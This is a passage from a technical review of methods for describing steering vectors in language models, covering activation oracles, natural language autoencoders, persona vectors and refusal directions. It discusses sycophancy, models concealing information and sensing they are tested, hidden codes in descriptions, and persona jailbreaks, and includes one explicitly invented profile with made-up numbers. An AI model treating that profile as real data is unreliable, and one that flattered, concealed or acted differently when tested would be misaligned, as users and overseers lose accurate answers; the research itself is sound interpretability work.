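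An auditing agent used the oracle's answers to form hypotheses about the fine-tuning, and these scored an average of 2 out of 5. A score of 2 means the agent identified the subject of the training, and a higher score requires noticing that something is wrong with the model more generally. Most of the models behaved normally on other subjects, so a higher score may not have been possible. An existing method that steers the model with the difference did equally well but needed tuning for each task. The oracle achieved its score without being trained on differences, though the score mostly measures whether the agent identified a subject rather than a behavior.

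#### Evidence that oracles guess

Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use*, found that the released oracles often answer without using much of the activation. They wrote 25 pairs of problems, one complete and one with necessary information missing, and had Qwen3 32B work on both. They took 54 fragments of its answers that could belong to either case, such as "No, because it's a", and asked the oracle whether information was missing. For 53 of the 54 fragments, the oracle gave the same answer whether the model had been working on the complete or the incomplete problem. It never identified what was missing, and it reported missing information 59% of the time when the problem was complete.

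The activations at these fragments may not contain the answer. In that case, even a perfect oracle couldn't give it, and its output would state this. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their oracles aren't trained to express uncertainty and often produce an answer anyway.

An oracle can also be right for the wrong reason. It might reconstruct the nearby text from the activation and answer from that, which Jakkli and colleagues call text inversion. Most of the training examples reward this skill. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) reports that on some tasks, descriptions of activations contain nothing the describing model couldn't get from the input text. The oracle may instead answer from its own knowledge, a problem that the workshop version, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, also raises. When Jakkli and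 colleagues asked what a Chinese model was concealing about politically sensitive events, the oracle sometimes revealed more without any activations.

A steering vector comes from multiple texts, so there is no single passage to reconstruct. But those texts can share words or a format. For example, if a sycophancy vector still contains the difference between the answer letters A and B, an oracle might describe a multiple-choice test.

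Jakkli and colleagues did find that the oracle was somewhat sensitive to steering. They steered the model with a vector for talking like a pirate, at strengths from 0 to 1. At 0.15 the text was almost identical to the unsteered text, and a language model that read only the text detected no change, but the oracle did. However, one of the questions was whether the model was behaving strangely, and any large enough disturbance might lead an oracle to answer yes. Steering with a random vector of the same size would show whether the oracle had detected the pirate vector specifically or just a disturbance.

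#### Better training and measures of confidence

In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce guessing by changing the training data. They had a language model split another model's written reasoning in two and write a question about the second part that would be hard to answer from the text of the first part alone. They also supplied activations from five layers and injected them more strongly. The score on their benchmark, where 0 is chance, rose from 0.244 to 0.435, and their measure of how well the oracle avoids invented details rose from 68.8% to 84.6%.

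They also dispute the claim that oracles can hardly detect sycophancy. The Qwen oracles tend to answer "No" to everything, which gave an accuracy of 50% on one sycophancy task. But the relative scores of "Yes" and "No" separated the cases with an AUC of 0.83. This bias toward "No" doesn't fully explain the weak result of Jakkli and colleagues, because their best figure, 0.60, was already an AUC. Differences between the tasks may explain the rest.

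Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) found in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* that an oracle's stated confidence is useless. They tested four oracles on 20 secret words, with 6,000 samples for each oracle and method. Asked to rate its confidence from 0 to 100, the Gemma 2 9B oracle wrote "100" almost every time. The table gives the range over the four oracles. The AUC measures how well the confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

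| Source of the confidence score | Accuracy of the answers | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Number that the oracle writes | 22–43% | 0.40–0.53 |
| Agreement among 20 sampled answers | 22–43% | 0.72–0.89 |
| Score of each of the 20 candidate words | 53–65% | 0.92–0.96 |

When the oracle answered in free text, its wrong answers were mostly generic words such as "secret" or "password", often copied from the question. When the researchers restricted it to the 20 candidates, it chose the right word in a third to a half of the cases it had gotten wrong. Without activations, its input would be identical for every word and it could be right only one time in 20, so it evidently gets some information from the vectors.

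Bauer and colleagues filtered answers to the secret-word task by agreement between samples. Overall, 46.6% of answers were right, but 94.3% were right when at least eight of ten samples agreed, which happened for only 19.4% of the items. Agreement is less reassuring for a steering vector, because nobody knows the right answer in advance. An oracle strongly biased toward one answer would repeat it even when it was wrong, and only a comparison with other vectors would reveal the error.

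The results for candidate words suggest a better way to question an oracle about a behavioral vector. A researcher could list 20 behaviors, score each one, and repeat this with random vectors and with vectors for the other behaviors on the list. This method can only confirm a description the researcher already suspects, because the list has to include the right behavior.

### Natural language autoencoders

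An oracle can guess an answer from the question it is asked. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) removed the question in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two models that start as copies of the one under study. The verbalizer receives an activation $h$ and writes a description. The reconstructor receives only the description and produces an activation $\hat h$. Reinforcement learning rewards the verbalizer for descriptions from which the reconstructor can recover $h$.

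The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2}$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always produced the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. Both models first practiced on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 had written, which gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Further training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

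A description can have a high FVE and still omit the component of interest. A behavioral direction may account for so little of the variance among activations that leaving it out would barely lower the score.

#### True and false claims

The descriptions contain many false details. For a text about Korean history, the verbalizer named a historical source that the text didn't mention. Claims about a text's theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred at neighboring tokens were more reliable. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training.

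Reconstruction can partly detect these errors. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted one claim at a time, deleting true claims hurt the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but only on average. They could verify only claims about the input text, because nobody can check a claim about what the model was thinking against a transcript.

The verbalizer's wording could also carry information in a code that only the reconstructor can decode. To test for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the text.

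Later papers object that rebuilding an activation from a sentence doesn't show that the sentence describes it correctly. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that descriptions from a closely related system by Chalnev identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Simple linear probes still classified the same activations better than the descriptions did. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) therefore evaluates each claim in a description separately and uses reconstructions paired with the wrong activations to establish the score expected by chance.

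*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the problem to reconstructing a single activation. Suppose activations have one dimension, and one description fits −1 and 1 equally well. A second fits 0 three-quarters of the time, and −2 and 2 an eighth of the time each. The best single guess for both is 0, with an average squared error of 1, so training gives both descriptions the same reward although they allow different activations. The paper's alternative, Flow-NLA, rewards a description according to the whole range of activations that fit it. In Qwen, Gemma and Apertus models, this slowed the growth of invented details without making the descriptions less useful.

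#### Reading a steered model

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their NLA on a steered model. They subtracted Claude Opus 4.6's activations on a neutral prompt from those on a prompt saying the model was being tested. They added the resulting vectors during six evaluations, and a grader checked the NLA descriptions for signs that the model believed it was in a test. Positive steering made such signs more common in all six evaluations, and negative steering made them less common. In two of the evaluations, the model's answers never mentioned a test.

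The descriptions therefore change as expected when the vectors are applied. But steering also changed the model's answers, which affected the activations too, and the grader was looking for one idea chosen in advance. Someone who didn't know what the vectors did might not have noticed the idea of a test among everything else in the descriptions. The verbalizer also never received a vector on its own. It was trained on activations that all contained the components a contrastive vector lacks, so it might have the same difficulty with a bare steering vector that an SAE has.

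#### Steering by editing a description

The reconstructor can also turn a change of wording into a steering vector. If $z$ is a description and $z'$ an edited version, then

$$\Delta = \mathrm{AR}(z') - \mathrm{AR}(z)$$

where AR is the reconstructor. In one experiment, Opus 4.6 was about to finish a rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description, then added $\Delta$ at the end of the first line. About half the time, the model finished with the new rhyme.

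This could work simply by promoting the word "mouse", so a second experiment is more informative. A system prompt rewarded even numbers while the user asked for an odd one, and the model usually gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, and the resulting vector produced more odd numbers than a random vector, even though the edit didn't say which kind of number to give. However, they note that the model's initial preference for even numbers is sensitive to small changes in the prompt and doesn't seem to replicate through the public interface.

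*VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) applied the method to reasoning. Vitenko trained an NLA for Qwen3-1.7B and took descriptions from 35 points where the model was about to doubt itself, all in one solution. The last paragraph of each description predicted what would come next. Vitenko replaced it with a prediction that the solution would continue, rebuilt activations from the original and edited descriptions, and averaged the differences between them. This gave one fixed direction, which Vitenko added at paragraph breaks while the model reasoned about other problems.

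On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the direction cut generated tokens by 45.8% and accuracy by 0.82 percentage points. On the harder MATH-500, it cut tokens by 31.3% and accuracy by 3.05 points. Random directions didn't shorten the reasoning. A prompt asking for concise solutions was nearly as good on GSM8K, cutting tokens by 34.9% with no clear loss of accuracy.

Three results show that the edit, "continue instead of doubting", is too simple a description of the direction.

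- In a small test, this direction and a contrastive one each removed about 90% of the paragraphs that began with doubt. But the edited direction shortened the median reasoning by 55% and the contrastive one by 27%, so the edited direction does more than suppress doubt.
- Five paraphrases of the replacement text gave directions with an average cosine similarity of only 0.754.
- Vitenko also inserted the opposite prediction, a sentence beginning "Wait, let me double-check that". The resulting direction did not increase doubt, while reversing the original direction nearly doubled it at a quarter of the full strength.

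The descriptions at those 35 points already predicted doubt, which may be why adding more had little effect. At ordinary points in the reasoning, single edits of this kind raised the share of next paragraphs that began with doubt from 8.8% to 35.1%.

Vitenko didn't test whether the verbalizer's descriptions were necessary. The reconstructor might produce much the same direction from handwritten sentences about checking and continuing, without the verbalizer reading any activations. The NLA was also weak on reasoning, where its FVE was 0.30, compared with 0.63 on web and chat text.

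### Learning a new word

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) asked the steered model itself to describe the vector, rather than training a second model to do so. They added a new word to the vocabulary of Gemma-3-4B-IT and trained only that word's input embedding. The training prompts ended with a request for an answer of the kind named by the new word, and the target responses had a particular property, such as flattery, refusal or incorrectness. The learned vector enters with the prompt, like the steering tokens of Radevski and colleagues.

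The researchers then asked the model what the new word meant. Since the model could make up a definition, they tested each one by putting it in the prompt in place of the word. The table shows how much of the difference between ordinary answers and the training answers each version reproduced. For flattery, ordinary answers scored 1.6 out of 10 (0%) and training answers scored 8.5 (100%).

| Behavior | New word | Longer description | Best one-word synonym |
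|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |

Sentences describe these behaviors much better than single words do, which supports the move away from token lists. But a second model helped write the longer descriptions. Gemma answered twelve questions about each new word, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a stronger model, condensed the answers into one prompt. The questions contained the new word and could set off the behavior, so Gemini could have inferred flattery from flattering answers even if none of them mentioned it. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that something similar happened with "like".

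A description can also pass the test without being accurate. The description for wrong answers lists random strings of characters, misspellings and refusals to engage. Such answers would count as wrong, and they scored higher than the training data, but that doesn't show that the new word means gibberish.

Some synonyms look unrelated to the behavior but still produce it. For example, the word for single-sentence answers had the synonym "lack". Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" reduced the average length from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and the same request also shortened Gemini's answers. Hewitt and colleagues call such cases machine-only synonyms. An odd word in a description is therefore not always an error, and some odd words in token readouts may not be errors either.

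However, many synonyms seem to come from the word that the training started from. The embedding for short answers began as "accurate", and its synonyms were "exact", "precise", "accurate" and "identical". The embedding for frequent use of "like" began as "single", and its synonyms were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". In a prompt, "accurate" alone reproduced 27% of the effect on length, so part of the success of "exact" (36%) does not come from what training added to the new word.

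To describe an existing steering vector this way, researchers could train a new word on the steered model's answers and ask for a definition. The definition would describe the vector's effect but not the vector itself. Two perpendicular vectors that cause the same flattery would produce the same training data and probably the same definition.

### Reading or guessing

One can test whether a description depends on a vector by changing only the vector. SAEs fail this test when they encode a steering vector directly, because a vector of zeros gives nearly the same features. Oracles pass it for secret words but fail it for missing information. An NLA's verbalizer always gets the same prompt, so any consistent difference between its descriptions must come from the activations. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) ranks candidate phrases for an activation, and its method includes a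 check that swaps the activation, keeps the candidates fixed and tests whether the ranking changes.

Passing this test doesn't make a description true. A verbalizer could write a different false description for every vector and still pass, because each description would depend on its vector. For a behavioral direction, one also has to check that the description predicts what steering does. Hewitt and colleagues test whether a description names the right effect by putting it in a prompt. Passing the description through an NLA's reconstructor and steering with the result is closer to a test of the vector, but the result also depends on what the reconstructor has learned to associate with the sentence.

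None of these studies tests an oracle or an NLA on a behavioral vector whose token readout is known to be incoherent. The refusal vector in Llama 3.2 3B that reads as "istan" and "nowhere" would be a good first case. Its effect is well established, so a wrong description would be easy to recognize. Reversing the vector's sign should change the description, and random vectors should not be described as "refusal" more often than as the other behaviors on a list.

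## Describing a direction by its contexts, neighbors and effects

Researchers can measure a steering vector first and name it afterwards, rather than starting with a description and testing it. They can look at the texts on which the model's own activations point along the vector, the known directions near it, and what changes when they add it to the activations. These measurements can give a clear profile of a vector even if its token readout is incoherent.

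### Texts that align with a direction

To find a direction's contexts, researchers run the model without steering and take the dot product of its activations with the vector. The highest-scoring texts are examples of whatever the direction tracks.

Persona vectors are the best-known application. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced them in 2025 as contrastive vectors for character traits, with a largely automatic procedure that starts from a written description of the trait. Researchers use them to steer, to monitor fine-tuning and to filter training data. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, adapted the procedure to two open models, OLMo-3-7B and Apertus-8B:

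1. Write one set of prompts that elicits the trait and another that suppresses it.
2. Have the model answer 20 questions under five phrasings of each instruction.
3. Have a second model grade every answer for the trait and for coherence, and discard those that fail.
4. Compute a contrastive vector from the remaining answers, using all their tokens.

The scores track some traits better than others. *Neural Transparency* (2025) compared persona-vector scores with the traits that different system prompts bring out. The scores explained 73 to 90% of the variance for empathy, sociality, formality, funniness and toxicity, 56 to 57% for sycophancy and encouragement, and 34% for hallucination. The paper suggests that refusals left too few examples of safety-relevant traits, although toxicity was in the highest group.

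The answers a vector is derived from are also contexts that help describe it, and they can cover a narrower range of behavior than its name suggests. Moskvoretskii and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the answers used for their sycophancy vector into types. Emotional validation was rare throughout training, so the vector may not cover comforting flattery.

### Position among other directions

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, built a catalog of directions to compare other vectors with. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, from consultant to leviathan, and answer 240 questions under five system prompts per role. A judge discarded answers that didn't take on the role. They averaged the activations over the remaining answers to get one vector for each role, or two if the model sometimes played it while still identifying as an AI.

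The largest component of variation among these vectors was nearly the same in all three models. Bards, ghosts and other fantastical characters lie at one end, and evaluators, reviewers and consultants at the other. The model's ordinary assistant activation is almost at the consultants' end of this component, but in the middle range of the other leading components.

The Assistant Axis, like the axes of Yoo and colleagues, is the ordinary assistant's average activation minus an average over roles. Lu and colleagues compared it with vectors for 240 traits. In Qwen, the traits at the assistant end include "transparent", "grounded" and "flexible", and the traits at the other end include "enigmatic", "subversive" and "dramatic". These neighbors are much more informative than "-pill", which the logit lens gave for the English axis that Yoo and colleagues built from other roles in the same model.

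Because the axis subtracts the average role vector, the roles necessarily lie toward its far end, so the traits are better evidence. Searching a catalog can also find only what someone put into it. The second component runs from "hive" and "swarm" to "teenager" and "amateur" in Qwen and Llama, but Gemma's is different. Lu and colleagues put question marks after their names for the third component.

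The distance between two steering vectors also doesn't reliably predict how different their effects are. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted persona vectors after only 0.22% of OLMo's pretraining. These early vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the final ones, but they still steered the finished chat model toward the same traits. This would be expected if many vectors can have the same effect.

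Lu and colleagues also studied the contexts that move replies along the axis, using conversations in which another model played the user. The content of the latest user message explained 53 to 77% of the variance in where the model's reply fell on the axis. Requests for checklists, edits and technical explanations kept replies at the assistant end. Emotional disclosures, requests for a particular literary voice and questions about the model's inner experience moved replies away from that end. Some of this may reflect subject matter, since a poem and a checklist would produce different activations whoever wrote them.

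### What changes, and by how much

Steering separates the persona from the subject matter because it leaves the prompt unchanged. Lu and colleagues used jailbreaks that assign the model a harmful character. Without steering, these jailbreaks succeeded 65 to 89% of the time. Steering toward the assistant end made harmful answers much rarer, usually because the model redirected its answer rather than refusing.

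"Assistant" describes one end of the axis in all three models, but the opposite end needs a separate description for each. When steered away from the assistant, Qwen often claimed to be human and invented a birthplace and years of experience. Gemma more often adopted nonhuman characters, and Llama adopted human and nonhuman characters about equally often. At high strengths, Llama and Gemma shifted to mystical, poetic prose.

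The level of a behavior before steering matters as much as the change steering produces. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, measured dose-response curves for 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, with multipliers from 0 to 2.5. They call a trait natural if it scores at least 70 out of 100 without steering and gains no more than 10 points with it. By their counts, 24 traits are natural in Qwen, including all nine that concern working as an agent, such as being resourceful. Adding a vector for a behavior already near its maximum shows little about the vector. Subtracting it would be more informative, but Zeng and colleagues didn't do this systematically.

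### Harmfulness and refusal

Two directions can have the same effect on one test and opposite effects on another. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found such a pair in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B.

One study compared activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last of the formatting tokens that follow it. At the end of the request, activations grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful, even when the model went on to refuse a harmless request or accept a harmful one. At the last formatting token, they grouped by whether the model would refuse. The difference between activations for harmful and harmless requests at the earlier position gave a harmfulness direction, and the difference between activations for refused and accepted requests at the later position gave a refusal direction.

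Steering with either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction can make a model refuse ordinary harmless requests, so this effect alone doesn't distinguish them. At its best layer in Llama 3, the harmfulness direction produced refusals 94% of the time and the refusal direction 100%. But the two have a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in Llama 2.

To separate them, Zhao and colleagues designed a reply-inversion test. After each request they added a question, such as "Could this user prompt cause harm?", and told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. A model that starts classifying a harmless request as harmful should switch from "No" to the agreeable-sounding "Certainly".

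| Request | Intervention | Answer without steering | Answer with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Add harmfulness | "No" | Moves to "Certainly" |
| Harmless | Add refusal | "No" | Mostly stays "No" |
| Harmless | Subtract refusal | "No" | Tends toward "Certainly" |
| Harmful | Subtract harmfulness | "Certainly" | Moves to "No" |
| Harmful | Subtract refusal | "Certainly" | Mostly stays "Certainly" |

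Adding the harmfulness direction therefore pushes the answer the same way as subtracting the refusal direction, although adding either one makes the model refuse ordinary requests. Counting refusals alone would not have distinguished the two directions.

The test supports "harmfulness" better than "refusal", because "No" is a valid answer to the added question and a model that gives it hasn't refused. The results would also fit a direction that favors negative replies in general. One could check this by adding the direction while the model answers a question like "Is Paris in France?" If the model said "No", the direction would need a broader name.

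Zhao and colleagues also applied the two interventions at different positions. They added the harmfulness direction only before the inversion question, but added the refusal direction at every input token because it had almost no effect when added to the request alone. Part of the contrast could come from this difference, so a profile has to record where the vector was added as well as how strongly.

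Even "harmfulness" may be too broad a description. In Qwen2, subtracting a direction computed from hateful and violent requests made the model answer "No" for every test request of that kind. A direction computed from political campaigning requests did so for 32%, and the average over all categories was 52%.

This test would suit the refusal vector for Qwen 3 8B that reads as "illegal" and "unethical". The test could show whether the vector changes the model's judgment of a request or only its response.

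### Searching for an equivalent prompt

If a prompt moves the model's activations in the same way as a vector, the prompt might serve as a description. Saini, Tang and Liu (2026), in *Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent*, search for prompts that do the reverse and point away from an unwanted persona. Their method, RESGA, looks for an eight-token prompt $t$ that maximizes

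$$f(t) = -\frac{\langle e(t), v\rangle}{\lVert e(t)\rVert}$$

where $v$ is the persona vector and $e(t)$ is the activation at the prompt's last token. A penalty discourages token sequences that the model finds improbable. The search keeps 100 candidates, uses gradients to choose promising replacements for single tokens, and repeats this 1,000 times. During the search, it appends the candidates to questions from the task, so that a prompt has to work in many contexts.

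The table gives the share of questions on which each model preferred the sycophantic answer. A score of 50% means that it favored neither agreement nor disagreement.

| Intervention | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.5% | 86.0% | 82.0% |
| Steering vector | 54.5% | 79.0% | 80.0% |
| Prompt found with the sycophancy vector | 49.9% | 50.6% | 62.7% |
| Prompt found with a random direction | 74.1% | 84.6% | 81.5% |

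The random-direction control shows that the persona vector guides the search to something useful, but the prompts are often as hard to interpret as a bad token list. One prompt for sycophancy in Llama is "Confederate Telegraph, its editor and publisher,". Starting from a readable sentence helps. The search turned "It is important to correct misconceptions respectfully" into "question. It is essential to correct misconceptions", and the error rate fell from 71.2% to 51.7%.

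A score near 50% is ambiguous because a model that chose at random would also get it. Some prompts worked simply by containing the letter B, because the sycophantic answer was often option A.

The objective uses only one component of the activation, so it does not make a prompt fully equivalent to a vector. Injecting the steering vector raised the number of active SAE features from about 50 per token to more than 150. Prompts from a second version of the method, which builds its target from SAE features, left the number at 50 to 60. To describe a vector, one would reverse the sign of the objective, keep only readable prompts and check that they reproduce the vector's effects on new questions.

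### An invented profile of a "sycophancy" vector

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes sycophantic agreement, where a model repeats a user's false claim despite having learned the correct answer, from genuine agreement with true claims and from praise. In Qwen3-30B, steering along the direction for each behavior changed that behavior by 9 to 17 percentage points on average across layers, and changed the others by about one point or less. The two agreement directions were almost identical in early layers but nearly perpendicular by layer 25. A vector computed from mixed examples can overlap with all three directions, which may be why earlier researchers could steer "sycophancy" without separating them.

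The profile below is invented, including all the numbers. A researcher has a contrastive vector called "sycophancy" and tests it on 200 simple questions that the model answers correctly by itself. In each prompt the user states an answer, which is false in 100 cases and true in the other 100. The researcher also counts praise, both of the user ("you're brilliant") and of the user's work, because *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) finds that most sycophantic praise is about the outcome of the user's work.

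| Vector and multiplier | Agrees with false claims | Agrees with true claims | Praises | Coherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sycophancy", −2 | 2% | 71% | 4% | 98% |
| None | 6% | 97% | 5% | 99% |
| "Sycophancy", 1 | 21% | 98% | 6% | 99% |
| "Sycophancy", 2 | 48% | 99% | 7% | 97% |
| "Sycophancy", 4 | 70% | 74% | 8% | 62% |
| 20 random vectors of equal length, 2 (average) | 7% | 96% | 5% | 98% |

The effect on false claims is large and grows with the multiplier. The highest result for any random vector is 11%, compared with 48% for the "sycophancy" vector. If the "sycophancy" vector were another random vector, it would have had a one in 21 chance of ranking first. At a multiplier of 4, over a third of the answers are incoherent, so that row is weak evidence about sycophancy.

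Praise hardly changes, so this isn't a flattery vector. It affects agreement with true claims as well as false ones. In the negative row, subtracting the vector lowers agreement with true claims by 26 points and with false claims by only 4. The positive rows look selective for false claims because agreement with true claims starts at 97% and has almost no room to rise. Someone who subtracted the vector to reduce sycophancy would mostly make the model reject correct statements.

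The researcher then repeats the test on false claims with a multiplier of 2 and different wording:

- Five paraphrases of the prompts give 43 to 52%.
- German and Hindi translations give 45% and 40%.
- Questions like "Am I wrong to think that 7 + 5 = 13?", where agreeing with the user takes a "No", give 44%.
- Claims that the user attributes to a neighbor give 11%, compared with 5% without steering.

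The vector therefore makes the model agree with what the user asserts, whether or not it is true, and "agreement with the user" is a better label than "sycophancy". Other results would have called for other labels:

| Result | Label |
|---|---|
| Praise rises and agreement doesn't | Flattery |
| False agreement falls with subtraction and true agreement doesn't | Sycophantic agreement |
| The model says "Yes" even where agreeing takes a "No" | Affirmative wording |
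| The model accepts the neighbor's claims just as often | Acceptance of any stated claim |
| The effect disappears in translation | A response to English phrasing |
| Random vectors work as well | None |

Equally long vectors for other behaviors would be a stricter control, because random vectors don't resemble the differences that real texts produce.

### Does the model use the direction?

A behavioral profile describes what happens when someone intervenes on a direction, but the model may never use that direction without the intervention. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge this limit, calling their claims "behavioral, not mechanistic" and noting that they didn't test random vectors.

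Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, provide a case where the distinction matters. They used system prompts to make Gemma 2 9B sycophantic out of warmth, a wish for approval or fear of conflict. Adding eight directions for the approval-seeking kind to a neutral run reproduced 98% of its effect on behavior. For the conflict-avoiding kind, the figure was 40%. But removing the corresponding directions from a sycophantic run changed the model's predictions less than 7% as much as erasing the layer's entire activation. The directions can cause the behavior, yet the model doesn't seem to need them. (They removed the directions at one layer and only at the last token, so the model could have recovered the information from elsewhere.)

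Unsteered activations help answer the objection. Lu and colleagues had three models, including Qwen, answer a harmless question in one of 275 roles, then asked a harmful one. The first answer's position on the Assistant Axis correlated at 0.39 to 0.52 with how often the model then gave harmful replies. These correlations are moderate, and position alone misses important differences between roles. "Angel" and "demon" are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gives more harmful answers. The role prompt could also cause both the position and the harmful replies without the axis having any effect.

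Their *activation capping* tests for a causal role without pushing activations to extreme values:

$$h \leftarrow h - v\cdot\min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\ 0)$$

Here $v$ is the Assistant Axis and $\tau$ is a threshold. If the activation's component along the axis is below $\tau$, the formula raises it to $\tau$. Otherwise it changes nothing. Lu and colleagues set $\tau$ at the 25th percentile of the values recorded in ordinary and role-playing answers. Capping activations in several layers at once in Qwen and Llama cut harmful answers to the persona jailbreaks by nearly 60%, with little or no loss on tests of general ability. This is better evidence than the effect of adding a large vector, because capping only restores a value that the model often produces itself.

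A researcher could extend the invented profile in the same way, first checking whether the vector's score on unsteered answers predicts which false claims the model accepts, then holding the score at its usual value to see whether the model accepts fewer of them. If both checks failed, "agreement with the user" would still correctly describe what adding the vector does, but there would be no reason to think the model relies on that direction when it agrees with someone.

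## What kind of concept a behavioral direction could be

A label such as "agreement with the user" leaves open what the direction represents in the model, if it represents anything. A behavioral vector with an incoherent readout could be:

- an ordinary concept that the lens reads badly
- an instruction to carry out some process
- a disposition, meaning a standing change in how the model responds to certain inputs
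- a bundle of several concepts that the examples happened to vary together
- a handle that moves the output without matching any concept the model uses

These answers compete less than they seem to, because "concept" can mean a word, a category, an ability or a causal role.

### An ordinary concept, badly read

On this view, a sycophancy vector does represent roughly sycophancy, and the logit lens fails to show it. The best argument for this view is that researchers keep finding readable words when they use better instruments. For instance, the J-lens of Gurnee and colleagues changed the readout of Qwen's assistant axis from "-pill" to "recommendations". If the view is right, better instruments should continue to yield readable descriptions, and each description should also fit the ordinary texts on which the direction is active.

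Here "concept" has to mean a category, not a word, or at least not a single token. A category applies to some texts and not to others, and it needn't have a token of its own.

But the category may not be an ordinary one. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, start from the premise that people and machines divide up the world differently, so machines have some concepts that people lack. Their best examples come from games. In a 2016 game that it won against Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo played a move no top player expected, and nobody has yet identified the general idea behind it. Other researchers extracted unfamiliar concepts from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to four grandmasters who had each won a world title, so people can learn a concept that has no name.

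Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim also distrust names that seem to fit. In 2017 OpenAI found a single unit in a network that tracked the sentiment of a text fairly well, and it became known as the sentiment neuron. They would write "sentiment" with a subscript M, for machine, as a reminder that what the unit tracks probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has worked out. The same caution would apply to a vector called "sycophancy".

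The vocabulary argument is weaker for flattery than for chess. AlphaZero learned by playing against itself and became better than any human, whereas language models learn to flatter largely from text by people, who have long had words for flattery. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim also concede that existing words might be enough to describe any concept, if the description is long. They object that long descriptions are unwieldy, as if one had to explain what a house is every time instead of saying "house". That would explain why single tokens fail, but not why sentences would. Their remedy, training a new word, makes a concept easy to refer to, which they acknowledge is different from understanding it.

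### An instruction

The method in *Representation Engineering* (Zou et al., 2023) distinguishes concepts, such as truthfulness, utility and emotion, from functions, such as lying and power-seeking. Concepts require declarative knowledge (knowing that something is so), and functions require procedural knowledge (knowing how to do something). For example, understanding what flattery is takes declarative knowledge, while flattering someone takes procedural knowledge.

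To find a concept, they show the model a text, ask how much of the concept it contains, and record the activation just before the answer. To find a function, they give a chat model the same task under two prompts, only one of which calls for it. They record activations at every token of the response, since the model has to carry out the function throughout. In both cases they compute differences between activations and take the main direction in which those differences vary.

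By this test, a sycophancy vector computed from answers belongs with the functions. Refusal vectors computed from requests, such as the one for Qwen 3 8B that reads as "illegal", are closer to the concepts, because the model hasn't refused anything yet.

A model can have a concept without acting on it. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, LLaMA-2 chat models chose the right answer 32% of the time on average. When Zou and colleagues used a truthfulness direction in the activations to choose answers, 57 to 61% were right. Another way of scoring the models' own answers gave 47%, so part of the gap comes from the scoring. The rest suggests the activations contain information about truth that the answers don't reflect.

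Nadaf defends the instruction view most explicitly, for function vectors. An example from Smith (2024), in *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, helps explain why an instruction might be unreadable. A program that repeats a step ten times keeps a counter, which corresponds to nothing in the program's input or output. If a model had a direction like that, we would have to know the procedure it belongs to in order to understand its purpose, because we couldn't infer it from the texts that activate the direction or the words it promotes.

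An instruction to flatter should be active while the model flatters someone and inactive while it reads about a courtier flattering someone. Adding it should change the model's own answers but not its judgment of whether a stranger's letter is flattering. The refusal direction of Zhao and colleagues nearly fits this description, since it produces refusals while mostly not changing the model's judgments of harm. This answer is true only if "concept" means an ability, as when people say a child has the concept of subtraction because she can subtract.

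One objection is that the distinction comes from how researchers obtain a vector, which doesn't show what the vector contains. A prompt that tells a model to lie mentions lying, so the topic could be present in the activations throughout the answer, alongside whatever carries out the lie. A more serious objection is that something has to read an instruction, so if a vector works as one, later layers should process it much like a written instruction with the same meaning. This seems only partly true for sycophancy in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where most of the effect of a written instruction lay outside the sycophancy vector.

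### A disposition

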